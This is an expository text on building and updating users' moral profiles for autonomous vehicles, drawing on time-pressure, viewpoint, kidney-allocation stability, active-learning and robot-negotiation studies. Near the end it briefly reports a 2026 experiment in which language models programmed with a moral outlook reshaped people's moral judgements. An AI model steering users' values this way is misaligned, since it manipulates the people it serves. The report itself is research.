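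| 7 | 128 in Denmark (all) | 28 dilemmas that mix most of these details | × 0.71 under time pressure; × 2.87 for the passenger's viewpoint compared with the pedestrian's |

Study 5 shows a problem with building a profile from such pictures. The passenger had no control over the car in either seat, but people were much more willing to sacrifice someone who sat where a driver would. A questionnaire could therefore record a lower regard for passengers just because of where the artist drew them.

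Time pressure had its largest effect in study 3. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3 percent of those under time pressure chose to sacrifice themselves for the two passengers, compared with 60 percent of those with time to think. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so these figures are uncertain.

The first four studies probably exaggerate the effect of time pressure. The survey software let people overrun the limit, so Frank and colleagues removed anyone in the hurried group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the other group who took less. This removed a quarter of study 1's participants. It also kept people who naturally decide fast in the hurried group while excluding them from the other. In study 7, the software enforced the limit, no one was excluded, and the effect of time pressure was weaker.

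Study 7 is also the only one in which the same people answered from all three viewpoints. Each participant made 84 choices. When they had time to think, they sacrificed the pedestrians 43 percent of the time if they imagined being a pedestrian and 58 percent if they imagined being in the car.

These ratios can be converted into changes in the weights of a moral profile, because in the logistic model a weight changes by the logarithm of the odds ratio. Maria's weight is again the value of a pedestrian minus the value of the car's passenger. Time pressure raises this weight by 0.82 in study 1 and by 0.34 in study 7. Changing from the pedestrian's viewpoint to the passenger's lowers it by 0.49 in study 1 and by 1.05 in study 7. Software estimated Maria's weight at 0.87 from her eight answers and the group norm. If she gave those answers while imagining herself as the pedestrian, and if the average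 shift in study 7 applied to her, her weight as a passenger would be −0.18, and the car would protect her instead of the pedestrian.

### Self-protection without the rush

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) examined viewpoint more closely in five online experiments in Germany. In the first four, they assigned each participant one viewpoint and showed them 16 scenarios for up to 15 seconds each. The effect sizes below compare the passenger's viewpoint with the pedestrian's. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

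| Experiment | Participants | People at risk | Effect of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 325, mostly students | 1 passenger; 1, 2, 5 or 10 pedestrians | 0.26 |
| 1b | 365 from an online panel | as in 1a | 0.23 |
| 2a | 312, mostly students | 1, 2, 5 or 10 passengers; 1 pedestrian | 0.22 |
| 2b | 388 from an online panel | as in 2a | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1,380 from an online panel | 5 passengers; 1 pedestrian | not tested |

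In all four comparisons, people were most willing to sacrifice the passengers when they imagined being the pedestrian, and least willing when they imagined being in the car. But most participants also wanted to save the greater number, even at their own expense, and a majority of those in the passenger's position would die to save two or more pedestrians. Increasing the number of pedestrians did not reliably reduce the effect of viewpoint. Among the students in experiment 1a, the effect fell from 0.19 with one pedestrian to 0.08 with ten, but in the panel it barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.11.

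Noble answers may be cheap, so experiment 3 tested whether people were just trying to look good. All participants imagined being a pedestrian whose life stood against those of five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should kill the five to save them. The others saw this statement together with a second one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or else with both or neither. Nobody could work out an individual's opinion from that, but the group's opinion follows from simple arithmetic. About 15.8 percent of Germans have a birthday in those two months. If a share *q* of the group wants the car to kill the five, the share who answer "both or neither" should be

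0.158*q* + 0.842(1 − *q*)

If 56.8 percent give that answer, *q* must be 40 percent. The experiment's estimate was 40.1 percent with the secret method and 41.0 percent with the direct question, so secrecy made no measurable difference. Apparently about 60 percent of people think they should die for the five, and about 40 percent will say openly that they shouldn't. But respondents in an online panel already have some anonymity, and customers whose carmaker knows their names might give answers that make them look better.

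Both research teams offered only two options, and in Bigman and Gray's experiment that format hid a wish for equal treatment. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) tested what people with that wish want the car to do. When the choice was between a man and a woman, a child and an elderly person, or a doctor and a homeless person, respondents mainly preferred impartiality, and the most popular way to achieve it was for the car to do nothing. A preference for inaction doesn't explain Frank and colleagues' results, since reversing the car's default path in study 2 had no significant effect. But some people who picked a side in either team's experiments may have had no real preference between passenger and pedestrian.

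### Conflicting evidence on haste

Mayer and colleagues' experiments support Frank and colleagues' findings on viewpoint. No direct replication of either set of experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and related studies of time pressure have conflicting results.

Frank and colleagues explain their results by a theory that people have two ways of deciding. A fast, emotional one follows rules such as "don't harm an innocent pedestrian", and a slower one counts lives. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the opposite pattern when they gave 119 Japanese students the classic trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several. Support for the sacrifice fell from 52.9 percent in quick answers to 43.7 percent after deliberation and 37.0 percent after a group discussion. In *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, an eight-second limit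 had no effect on the choices of 53 people, but that sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* also found no significant effect on moral judgements, in a much larger test with about 1,500 participants. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* summarises earlier experiments, with results in both directions and some null results.

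The most recent experiments, reported in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (Zhang and Huang, 2026), concern everyday help. In the first, 150 people at a Chinese university were asked whether they would abandon an important task to help someone in danger. They chose to help in 34 percent of the scenarios without a time limit, 62 percent with three seconds to decide and 69 percent with 1.9 seconds. In the second experiment, with 120 people, who needed the help mattered more than the time limit. Without a limit, participants would help a friend 91 percent of the time and a stranger 19 percent. The shortest limit raised the figure for strangers only to 35 percent. All the scenarios were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by choosing to help.

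This literature doesn't support correcting hurried answers by a fixed amount, because even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the question. In the studies closest to Maria's situation, a short deadline made people more considerate of others. If she makes a selfish choice in the car, being the passenger or being late is therefore a better explanation than having little time to decide, though none of these experiments tested the effect of being late.

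### Errors at one second

Haste can also make choices less consistent without shifting them in anyone's favour. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people drove a virtual car towards two obstacles, one in each lane, and chose which to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals and people. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

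In a few trials one lane was empty, so anyone who hit the obstacle in the other lane had almost certainly made a mistake. Drivers did this in 2.8 percent of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and in 12.0 percent when they had one. Since a random choice would be wrong half the time, the 12.0 percent rate is what we would expect if drivers chose at random in about a quarter of the trials. A model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted 91.6 percent of choices made with four seconds and 80.8 percent of those made with one, and the range of those values was half as wide with one second.

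If haste halved Maria's weight of 0.87, her chance of sparing the pedestrian would drop from 70 to 61 percent. Errors from haste bring her choices closer to a coin toss, but they can't make her consistently favour the passenger. A single choice to spare the passenger could be an error, but a run of such choices needs another explanation.

Virtual reality itself seems to affect people's choices less than time pressure does. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared the same kind of dilemma in virtual reality and in text, and found only minor shifts in what people chose.

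### Noise, evidence or instruction

Suppose Maria's car is about to pass a pedestrian walking along the edge of a narrow road. The car can stay on its current path or move left, which would give the pedestrian more room but bring Maria closer to oncoming traffic. Both options are legal. Assume her weight of 0.87 carries over from crash questions to this kind of decision, so her profile favours moving left. Maria tells the car to stay on its current path. We can read her order in three ways.

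Her choice could be noise, perhaps because a passing lorry startled her or she pressed the wrong button. In that case, the car should move left anyway and leave the profile unchanged. Sütfeld and colleagues' results make noise a plausible explanation when she has had only a second to react. But treating every unexpected choice as noise would be intolerable, because the car would overrule its owner whenever she departed from her profile, and she could never correct a profile that was wrong.

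Her order could instead be evidence about her lasting weights. Her eight answers left a lot of uncertainty, and she may care less about pedestrians than they suggested. In that case, the car should update her profile and act on the new estimate, whether or not that matches her order.

Maria's order could instead be an instruction. She may accept everything in her profile and still want something different today, and the car should then obey her now and return to the profile on the next trip. It should obey because she has the authority to decide, however well the order reflects her values. As with a selfish setting on the ethical knob, that authority is weaker here because she is shifting risk onto someone else.

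### Averaging the profile and the moment

For the second reading, statistics offers a standard formula, the precision-weighted average. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, so a more certain estimate counts for more:

combined weight = (*p*/*V*ₚ + *m*/*V*ₘ) / (1/*V*ₚ + 1/*V*ₘ)

Here *p* is the weight in the profile, *m* is the weight implied by the momentary judgement, and *V*ₚ and *V*ₘ are their variances. Maria's profile has *p* = 0.87 and *V*ₚ = 0.375. Suppose that software translates her order into *m* = −1, the weight of someone who would favour the pedestrian only 27 percent of the time. *V*ₘ says how far her momentary judgements tend to stray from her lasting weight. If they stray a lot, it might be 3, and the result is

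(0.87/0.375 − 1/3) / (1/0.375 + 1/3) = 1.99 / 3.00 = 0.66

The car still moves left. If a momentary judgement is as reliable as the whole profile, *V*ₘ is also 0.375, and the result is the midpoint between 0.87 and −1, about −0.07, so the car stays where it is. The decision changes when *V*ₘ is 0.43. These numbers are illustrative, and none of the cited studies uses this formula to combine a moral profile with a momentary judgement.

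| Reading of Maria's order | Weight the car uses now | Weight in her profile afterwards | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.87 | 0.87 | moves left |
| Evidence, with variance 3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | moves left |
| Evidence, with variance 0.375 | −0.07 | −0.07 | stays |
| Instruction | −1 | 0.87 | stays |

Treating the order as noise is equivalent to giving it infinite variance, but no variance can reproduce the last row. If the car treated Maria's order as perfectly reliable evidence, it would obey her now, but it would also change her profile to −1 and drive that way from then on. The averaging formula alone can't distinguish an order for today from a lasting preference.

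The viewpoint experiments contradict another of the formula's assumptions, that momentary judgements scatter evenly around the lasting weight. In study 7, moving from the observer's viewpoint to the passenger's lowered the weight by 0.67 on average. If Maria filled in her questionnaire as an observer and the software adds this difference back, her momentary judgement becomes −0.33 instead of −1. Even with a variance of 0.375, the combined weight is then +0.27, and the car moves left after all. Whether the car follows her momentary judgement can therefore depend on whether its designers treat a passenger's partiality towards herself as a distortion to remove or as part of what she values.

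The formula can also overcount repeated judgements. With a variance of 3, seven separate orders at −1 would be enough to flip the choice, but if Maria gave all seven because she was late for the same weekly meeting, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. The formula also assumes a single fixed weight, though her actual weights might change over days and weeks.

### Considered and spontaneous judgement

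How large *V*ₘ should be depends partly on whether a considered judgement reflects someone's values better than a spontaneous one. One argument for considered judgement is that it is more consistent, since the drivers in Sütfeld and colleagues' study made fewer plain mistakes when they had more time. A person who has thought about a choice can usually give reasons for it, and will still have to live with it afterwards. In study 7, viewpoint also mattered less to people who had time. The gap between the passenger's and the pedestrian's viewpoint was 15 percentage points for them and 23 for the hurried group, which suggests that thinking helps people look beyond their own viewpoint.

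That last point is weaker than it looks. In studies 1 and 2, the gap between the same two viewpoints was 13 and 17 points among people who had time, but 6 and 5 points among those who were hurried. Mayer and colleagues' participants favoured themselves even though they were under little pressure. People who have time to think can also use it to find excuses, and Zhang and Huang's participants were least helpful when they had no time limit. Someone who believes that people reveal their character in what they do without thinking would trust Maria's reflexes over her questionnaire answers.

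People may also have no lasting weight for either kind of judgement to reveal. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) argues that people continually construct their moral preferences. In its first experiment, 130 people chose which of two equally large groups of hostages to save, and the computer called choices "correct" according to an arbitrary rule about how the drawings arranged the people. Participants learned the rule and kept applying it after the feedback stopped, which is worrying for anyone who wants to store a profile for years. But they had no moral reason to prefer either group, so the experiment mainly shows that people are easy to steer when they have nothing else to go on. In the second experiment, participants dropped the rule when it conflicted with saving more people, so preferences with a reason behind them seem more stable.

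Considered judgement is probably the better default for a profile, provided the questions cover more than one viewpoint. One way to cover both the passenger's and the pedestrian's is to tell people that they are equally likely to be either, as Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) did in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Such questions need care, because Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) found in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* that their effect seems to depend on the order in which people receive the information.

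A spontaneous judgement deserves more weight when it responds to a fact that the profile lacks. If Maria tells the car to stay in its lane because she has seen an oncoming van drift over the centre line, her moral preferences are the same but she has better information, so the car should act on what she saw. If nothing in the scene is new and she is only late, her questionnaire answers are probably closer to what she would endorse tomorrow.

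### Why a crash leaves no time to ask

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres per second. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it stops within about 2 seconds and 14 metres. Without braking, it would travel 69 metres in the five seconds that Frank and colleagues gave their hurried participants. If there is time to ask Maria, there is normally also room to stop, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma arises only when somebody appears too close for the car to stop in time, which at this speed leaves about a second.

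Failed brakes are an exception, because the car might then roll towards a crossing for several seconds. Maria would still have to look up, understand who was in danger and what the options were, and answer. The participants in the experiments had read this information beforehand. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, argue that people can't process such events in the last second or two before a crash.

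People can act in the seconds before a crash if they are ready. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos from a simulated automated car and could make it change lanes when pedestrians appeared one, two or three seconds before impact. They generally avoided a group of five. But they were watching the road and had only one simple action to take, whereas a passenger in an autonomous vehicle may be reading. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a driving-simulator study by Wang and colleagues (2025), notes that drivers' actions in such moments may differ from their preferences, perhaps because they react by reflex, for example by turning right. If Maria grabbed the controls in the last second, there would be little reason for the car to treat the movement as a moral judgement.

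In a crash, the car has no time to ask the user what she wants, so it has to rely on the law and her existing profile. Behind a slow cyclist or a pedestrian on a narrow road, it can slow down for a few seconds and ask. It can also ask whether she means "just this once" or "from now on", which would distinguish a one-time instruction from evidence about her lasting weights better than any estimate of the variance.

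## Kidney-allocation studies and when to update a profile

Suppose Maria answers her car's questionnaire again after a year and mostly protects the passenger where she used to protect the pedestrian. She may have changed her mind or just been tired. How much the software should change her profile depends partly on how much people's moral answers normally vary. The best measurements of that variation come from surveys about kidney transplants.

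Kidney-allocation surveys are relevant to cars because the method is the same. Participants read about two patients and choose who should get the only available kidney, and researchers fit weights to the patients' features, as they do with Moral Machine answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) treats both kinds of survey as examples of one learning problem. The exact percentages may not apply to cars, because participants in the kidney surveys have nothing at stake, while Maria's own safety is one of the factors in her car's decisions.

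No study appears to have asked the same people the same driving questions on different days. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, and none of the driving studies it lists repeats its test over several days. Two other experiments come fairly close, but neither shows whether an answer about a car would be the same a week later. In *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* (2014), people driving a virtual train faced the same dilemma repeatedly, but in a single session. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) measured how acceptable people found a decision by a human driver or an AI before and after they saw its outcome.

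### How often people change an answer

The largest kidney-allocation study of this kind is *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025). Boerstler and colleagues (2024) had earlier asked fewer than 50 people per study the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the questions. On average, participants changed their answers to controversial cases 10 to 18 percent of the time.

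The 2025 study invited people to five sessions, about two days apart. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of patients, who differed in eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients' positions on the screen sometimes swapped. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

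Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer to a repeated case. Someone who sees a case six times and picks patient A five times has a response stability of 0.83. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

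A person's answers can change even when their values don't. If Maria's weight always stayed at 0.87, she would still depart from her usual answer in three cases out of ten. By the same logistic formula, the 6 and 20 percent in the kidney study correspond to constant differences in value between the patients of about 2.8 and 1.4.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was higher when people found a case difficult, used many features or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since a person with constant weights would also change their answers most often in close cases. The true rate of instability may also be higher than these figures, because only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions to be included, and they may be more careful than the rest.

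### Changes in the fitted weights

To look for changes in the weights themselves, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between these predictions, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

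Model stability is 1 when two models make identical predictions. If they agree on 80 percent of the comparisons and chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, it is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Two such models will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers don't determine eight weights exactly. But that error should be about the same whether the sessions are two days or eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, which suggests that preferences did change somewhat. The correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, so most people's preferences probably changed little over two weeks.

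Dividing the participants at the median of each measure gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| stable | unstable | 49 | The same, but they began with more complex models |
| unstable | stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
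| unstable | unstable | 153 | They kept using many features, whose importance shifted a lot |

The entropy of each person's model distinguished simplified reasoning from more random variation. Entropy measures how evenly a person's decisions draw on the eight features, from 0 when one feature decides everything to about 2.1 when all eight matter equally. It fell steadily in the two groups with stable answers, as it would if people were settling on a simpler rule, and stayed high in the other two. People whose answers and models were both unstable responded faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, so they may have deliberated less.

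Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on 80 percent of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. One had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the other, GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points.

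GPT-2, the pooled model, made more errors than the personal networks in every group. This is encouraging for personal profiles, since in the earlier simulations of Moral Machine respondents, eight answers from a person did not significantly improve a network trained on other people's answers. Here each person had given at least 180 answers. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because GPT-2 is also a different kind of model from the personal networks.

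For the least stable group, predictions got worse as more questions separated them from the training session. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Noise, which no profile can predict, could explain a higher error rate alone, but constant noise would not make the error rate rise as the questions got further from the training session.

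### Three ways to update a profile

Last year, Maria spared the pedestrian in six of eight questions. Those answers and the group norm together gave her a weight of 0.87 and a variance of 0.375. This year, she spared the pedestrian in only two of eight. Software could combine the two sets of answers in several ways.

Using a fixed profile means assuming that her true weight never changes, so old and new answers count equally. She has now spared the pedestrian eight times out of sixteen, and the new estimate is 0.10.

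A sliding window keeps only the most recent answers, here the last eight, and gives −0.51. It adapts quickly, but it discards useful evidence if she hasn't changed. A gentler version gradually reduces the weight of older answers. *A Two-Level Plackett-Luce Model for preference modeling in smart mobility platforms* (2026), which predicts the routes that travellers choose, multiplies the influence of each observation by a number β for every period of its age. If β is 0.9, an observation has about half its influence left after seven periods, and if β is 0, only the latest batch counts.

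A drifting profile assumes that Maria's true weight wanders slowly and unpredictably. It works as follows:

1. The software starts from the last estimate, 0.87, and its variance, 0.375.
2. For every month without new answers, it leaves the estimate alone but adds a small amount to the variance. If that amount is 0.05, the variance reaches 0.975 after a year.
3. When the new answers arrive, it applies Bayes' rule with the larger variance. Because the old estimate is now less certain, the new answers move it further, to −0.37.
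4. It stores the new estimate with its smaller variance, 0.34, which then starts to grow again.

| Method | New estimate | Standard deviation | Predicted chance of sparing the next pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed profile | 0.10 | 0.45 | 52% |
| Drifting profile | −0.37 | 0.58 | 41% |
| Sliding window | −0.51 | 0.59 | 38% |

The fixed profile has the smallest standard deviation because it uses the most answers. If Maria really has changed her mind, that small standard deviation overstates how accurately the profile describes her current preferences.

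The drifting profile comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes the filter's two phases in product recommendation systems: a prediction before each new observation and a correction after it. The method in *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015) also estimates from the data how fast preferences drift. These methods come from fields where errors do little harm, and none of the cited studies applies them to moral preferences.

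The effect of drift is easiest to see with a single momentary judgement. Take Maria's order to stay close to the pedestrian, which the software translated into a weight of −1 with a variance of 3. In the precision-weighted average, the share of the new judgement is the profile's variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

| Time since her last answers | Variance of the profile | Share of the new judgement | Weight after the order |
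|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 11% | 0.66 |
| 6 months | 0.675 | 18% | 0.53 |
| 1 year | 0.975 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 3.375 | 53% | −0.12 |

After five years without input from Maria, one order would reverse her profile. That can't be right, because the variance would by then be more than three times that of the whole group, which would make her profile less certain than a guess about a stranger. A sensible design would cap the variance at the group's value of 1, and might also let an old estimate move slowly back towards the group norm.

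The monthly amount matters just as much. If it is zero, the drifting profile behaves like the fixed one, and if it is very large, the profile behaves like the sliding window. *Anomaly Detection in Large Scale Networks with Latent Space Models* (2019), which tracks changing connections in networks, instead multiplies the variance by a "forgetting" factor and tunes it to the data. A carmaker could do the same if it had answers from the same people over several years. The kidney studies lasted two weeks, so they can't show how much moral weights drift while somebody owns a car.

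### A change of mind or a tired evening

All three methods assume that newer answers are at least as good as older ones. The groups with falling entropy cast doubt on this. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for these groups' simpler models. Participants may have become tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most, in which case software should favor their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they think by making many choices, in which case the later answers are better.

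Both explanations predict the same choices, so more data of the same kind won't show which is correct. Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of learning from choices alone. No updating method is therefore right for everyone. Giving recent answers more weight works when someone has really changed their mind, but a method that is robust to noise works better when the respondent is tired.

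Asking a third time helps somewhat. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) had people rate the same six dilemmas in three rounds, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could sacrifice one person to save five, and participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". None of the dilemmas was about driving. Between the first two rounds, the 288 participants moved to the other side of the scale in 14 percent of cases.

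Someone who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again before the third. If those people had changed their minds for a reason, most should have kept their new opinion. Only 16 percent of the 241 people who completed all three rounds said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-mindedness and reflection hardly predicted who would change. So most reversals over a week or two seem to be noise, and updating a car's profile of its user after each one would usually be a mistake.

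Three answers are still few for judging an individual. Suppose Maria has a fixed 70 percent probability of sparing the pedestrian each time she is asked. There is a 21 percent chance that her second answer will differ from her first and her third will match her second, which looks like a lasting change of mind. The timing of the repeats can help distinguish noise from drift. If she contradicts herself as often after a day as after a year, the cause is probably noise, whereas contradictions that become more common as the gap grows suggest drift.

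The repeated questions also have to use the same visual format. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), people gave more priority to physical damage and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car, when they saw traffic scenarios as 3D animations rather than schematic drawings. If Maria first answered questions with drawings on her phone and later with animations on the car's screen, the software could record the effect of the new format as a change in her values.

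A user's stated reasons can help decide whether to update their profile when their choices alone can't. If Maria says she has started walking to work and now notices how close cars come, her new answers probably deserve to replace the old ones. If she says she just wanted to finish the questionnaire, they don't. People can invent reasons afterwards, so a good explanation isn't proof, but the lack of one is a useful warning. Exosoul already asks users for reasons, but it uses them to interpret a single answer rather than to explain a change.

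The car could also ask her to confirm the change. It might show her a narrow road with a pedestrian, explain that it used to move left and would now stay on its path, and ask which she prefers. Her reply may be noisy too, so the car should ask when she has time, and preferably more than once. It could reasonably require stronger evidence for a change that increases the risk to other people than for one that reduces it. If it mistakes answers she gave while tired for a real change in her views, pedestrians could bear the extra risk for months.

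### Choosing the next question

People won't answer hundreds of questions about pedestrians, so software should choose its questions well. Active learning uses the previous answers to pick each new question so that the reply will be as informative as possible. If the software can already predict Maria's answer with 95 percent confidence, asking her adds little information. In the logistic model, the information an answer gives about the difference in value between two options is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that she picks one of them. This is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.05 for a 95 percent chance, so the evenly balanced question gives about five times as much information.

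But the kidney participants also contradicted themselves most in close calls, so active learning gathers many of the answers that people are least sure of. This can do harm if people's weights are changing or if the model of their inconsistency is wrong. Otherwise it does no harm, because the model already allows for more noise in close cases.

In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues compared two active methods with random questions. One asks about the pair closest to the current boundary between the two answers. The other is Bayesian and asks the question with the greatest expected gain in information. The simulated respondents departed from the usual assumptions in several ways:

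| Simulated respondent | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes preferences partway through, few features | The Bayesian method recovers quickly and beats random questions |
| Changes preferences drastically, many features | Both active methods do no better than random questions, or worse |
| Decides by a very different kind of rule from the one the software assumes | Active and random questions do about equally well |
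| Wavers mainly over close calls | The Bayesian method still beats random questions |
| Has weights that vary from answer to answer | Active questions help only if the variation is small |

Active methods perform poorly after a drastic change because their earlier questions were tailored to preferences the person no longer holds. In practice, the person's decision rule also probably differs from the software's. For example, someone who always protects a child, and considers other features only if no child is present, doesn't decide by a weighted sum, and even well-chosen questions about the weights won't reveal that.

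Most of the car's questions could be active ones, but a few could repeat old questions to measure stability, and a few could be random, to catch changes that the current profile would never lead the software to ask about. With eight questions a year, perhaps two would be repeats and one would be random, so it would take several years to learn how stable Maria's preferences are.

### When the car shapes the preferences it learns

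So far, Maria's preferences have changed independently of her car, but the car's decisions can also change what she wants next. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) studied this with an imaginary epidemic. Each participant answered 20 questions about which groups should receive a limited supply of cures, and had to give a reason for every choice.

In their model, each group has a weight *w* and a threshold *c*. The value of treating a share *x* of the group is

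*w* × min(*x*, *c*)

Once the share reaches *c*, treating more of the group adds nothing. Suppose someone gives the elderly a weight of 2 and a threshold of 0.6, and health workers a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.9. If the groups are equally large and don't overlap, this person wants cures to go to the elderly until 60 percent of them have been treated, and then to health workers. The person's choice reverses even though their weights and thresholds haven't changed.

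The participants' preferences did depend on earlier allocations, and their reasons largely matched what the model had learned. With only 33 usable responses, however, Chen and colleagues could not establish statistical significance. The idea still applies well to driving. Maria may be happy for her car to let three vehicles merge ahead of her, but feel that the fourth can wait. If her profile doesn't include what the car has just done, her objection to the fourth would look like noise or a new dislike of merging drivers.

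Maria's values could also shift towards whatever the car does. In one of the virtual-reality experiments that Pucci and Gagliardi review, people were more willing to program their car to sacrifice the driver for five pedestrians when they believed that others did so. A car that told Maria what most owners choose could influence her in a similar way. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment on a stronger form of influence, outside driving, with 124 people over three rounds. Some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a language model that researchers had programmed with a moral outlook, then gave their own final judgements. The later rounds tested whether any effect lasted.

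Even if the car doesn't influence Maria's values, it can learn an inaccurate profile by treating her silence as approval. Suppose she dislikes 30 of its next 100 decisions about pedestrians but objects to only three because she is reading most of the time. The car records 97 approvals, which imply a weight of ln(97/3) = 3.5 in favour of its usual choice, whereas her real opinions imply ln(70/30) = 0.85. The car then assigns high confidence to a profile that she has barely confirmed, and her next objection will hardly change it.

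To prevent this, the car could count silence as evidence only when there is reason to think she noticed the decision and could have objected. It could also keep the answers she gave before her first ride. If her current profile moves far from those answers, always toward what the car already does, the software should ask her about the difference before it continues learning.

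## Vehicles and robots that negotiate on behalf of their users

Maria's car may have an accurate profile of her preferences, but passengers in other cars have their own preferences and problems, which can conflict with hers. In *Don't You Agree with My Ethics?*, Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023) propose that cars settle such conflicts by automated negotiation, in which programs exchange offers until one side accepts or both run out of offers. In their scenario, two autonomous vehicles in a hospital car park head for the space nearest the entrance, and both passengers have an emergency. The paper presented only a design, and members of the same group later built a version for small robots. It does not seem to have been tested in cars.

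### From a profile to an agreement

The design works as follows:

1. The passenger uploads an ethical profile, for instance from a phone, and names a destination. The profile is a list of ethical principles in order of importance.
2. The car works out which tasks would get it there, predicts their outcomes, and checks these against the profile and traffic law.
3. When another car wants the same space, the two exchange offers. Each offer states what the cars would do.
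4. Each car scores the offers with a utility function, a formula that turns its own passenger's principles and the current situation into a number. It then accepts or rejects.
5. If the cars agree, they carry out the agreement. If no offer satisfies both profiles, they follow hard ethics alone, which here means the traffic rules.

A car may violate one of its user's principles when no option respects them all, and the negotiation tactic determines which principles it violates. Suppose Maria's principles are, in order of importance, to let ill people go first, to keep her appointments and to avoid holding up traffic. One agreement respects only the first principle, and another respects only the other two. The car picks the first agreement if its tactic is to protect the most important principles, and the second if its tactic is to minimise the number of violations. Memon and colleagues allow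 both tactics, so the same profile can lead to opposite behaviour depending on who configures the software.

### Grades and current status

In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) turned this design into working software and replaced the ranked principles with grades. As with Reichert and colleagues' robot, users grade dispositions, usually from 1 to 5, and report their current status separately. The grades can differ between contexts, such as an airport and a hospital. Each condition in the status, such as "injured" or "elderly", activates the matching disposition.

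This is a good way to combine a lasting profile with temporary circumstances. If Maria is late, she can say so, and her car needn't infer from her impatience that she has stopped caring about other people. She also can't give weight only to her own lateness, because her grade for people in a hurry applies to everyone who is in a hurry.

When a robot receives an offer, it calculates

utility = (its user's grades for the conditions the other side has disclosed) − (its user's grades for all of the user's own conditions)

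and accepts if the result is above zero. The full formula can also subtract grades for negative effects and add up several tasks.

In the paper's example, two robots are pushing Alice and Bob in wheelchairs to an airport lift that holds only one wheelchair. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and about to miss his flight. Alice's airport grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people, 5 for people in an emergency and 2 for people with a pet.

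1. Bob's robot discloses that he is elderly. Alice's robot calculates 2 − 3 = −1 and rejects the offer.
2. Alice's robot replies that she is injured. Bob's robot rejects this because of his flight.
3. Bob's robot adds that he has an emergency. Alice's robot calculates (2 + 5) − 3 = 4 and accepts, so Bob takes the lift.

The paper and its 2026 journal version give −2 for the first step. That would be right if Alice's fear of flying, which the table doesn't grade, counted for one more point, but Bob gets the lift either way.

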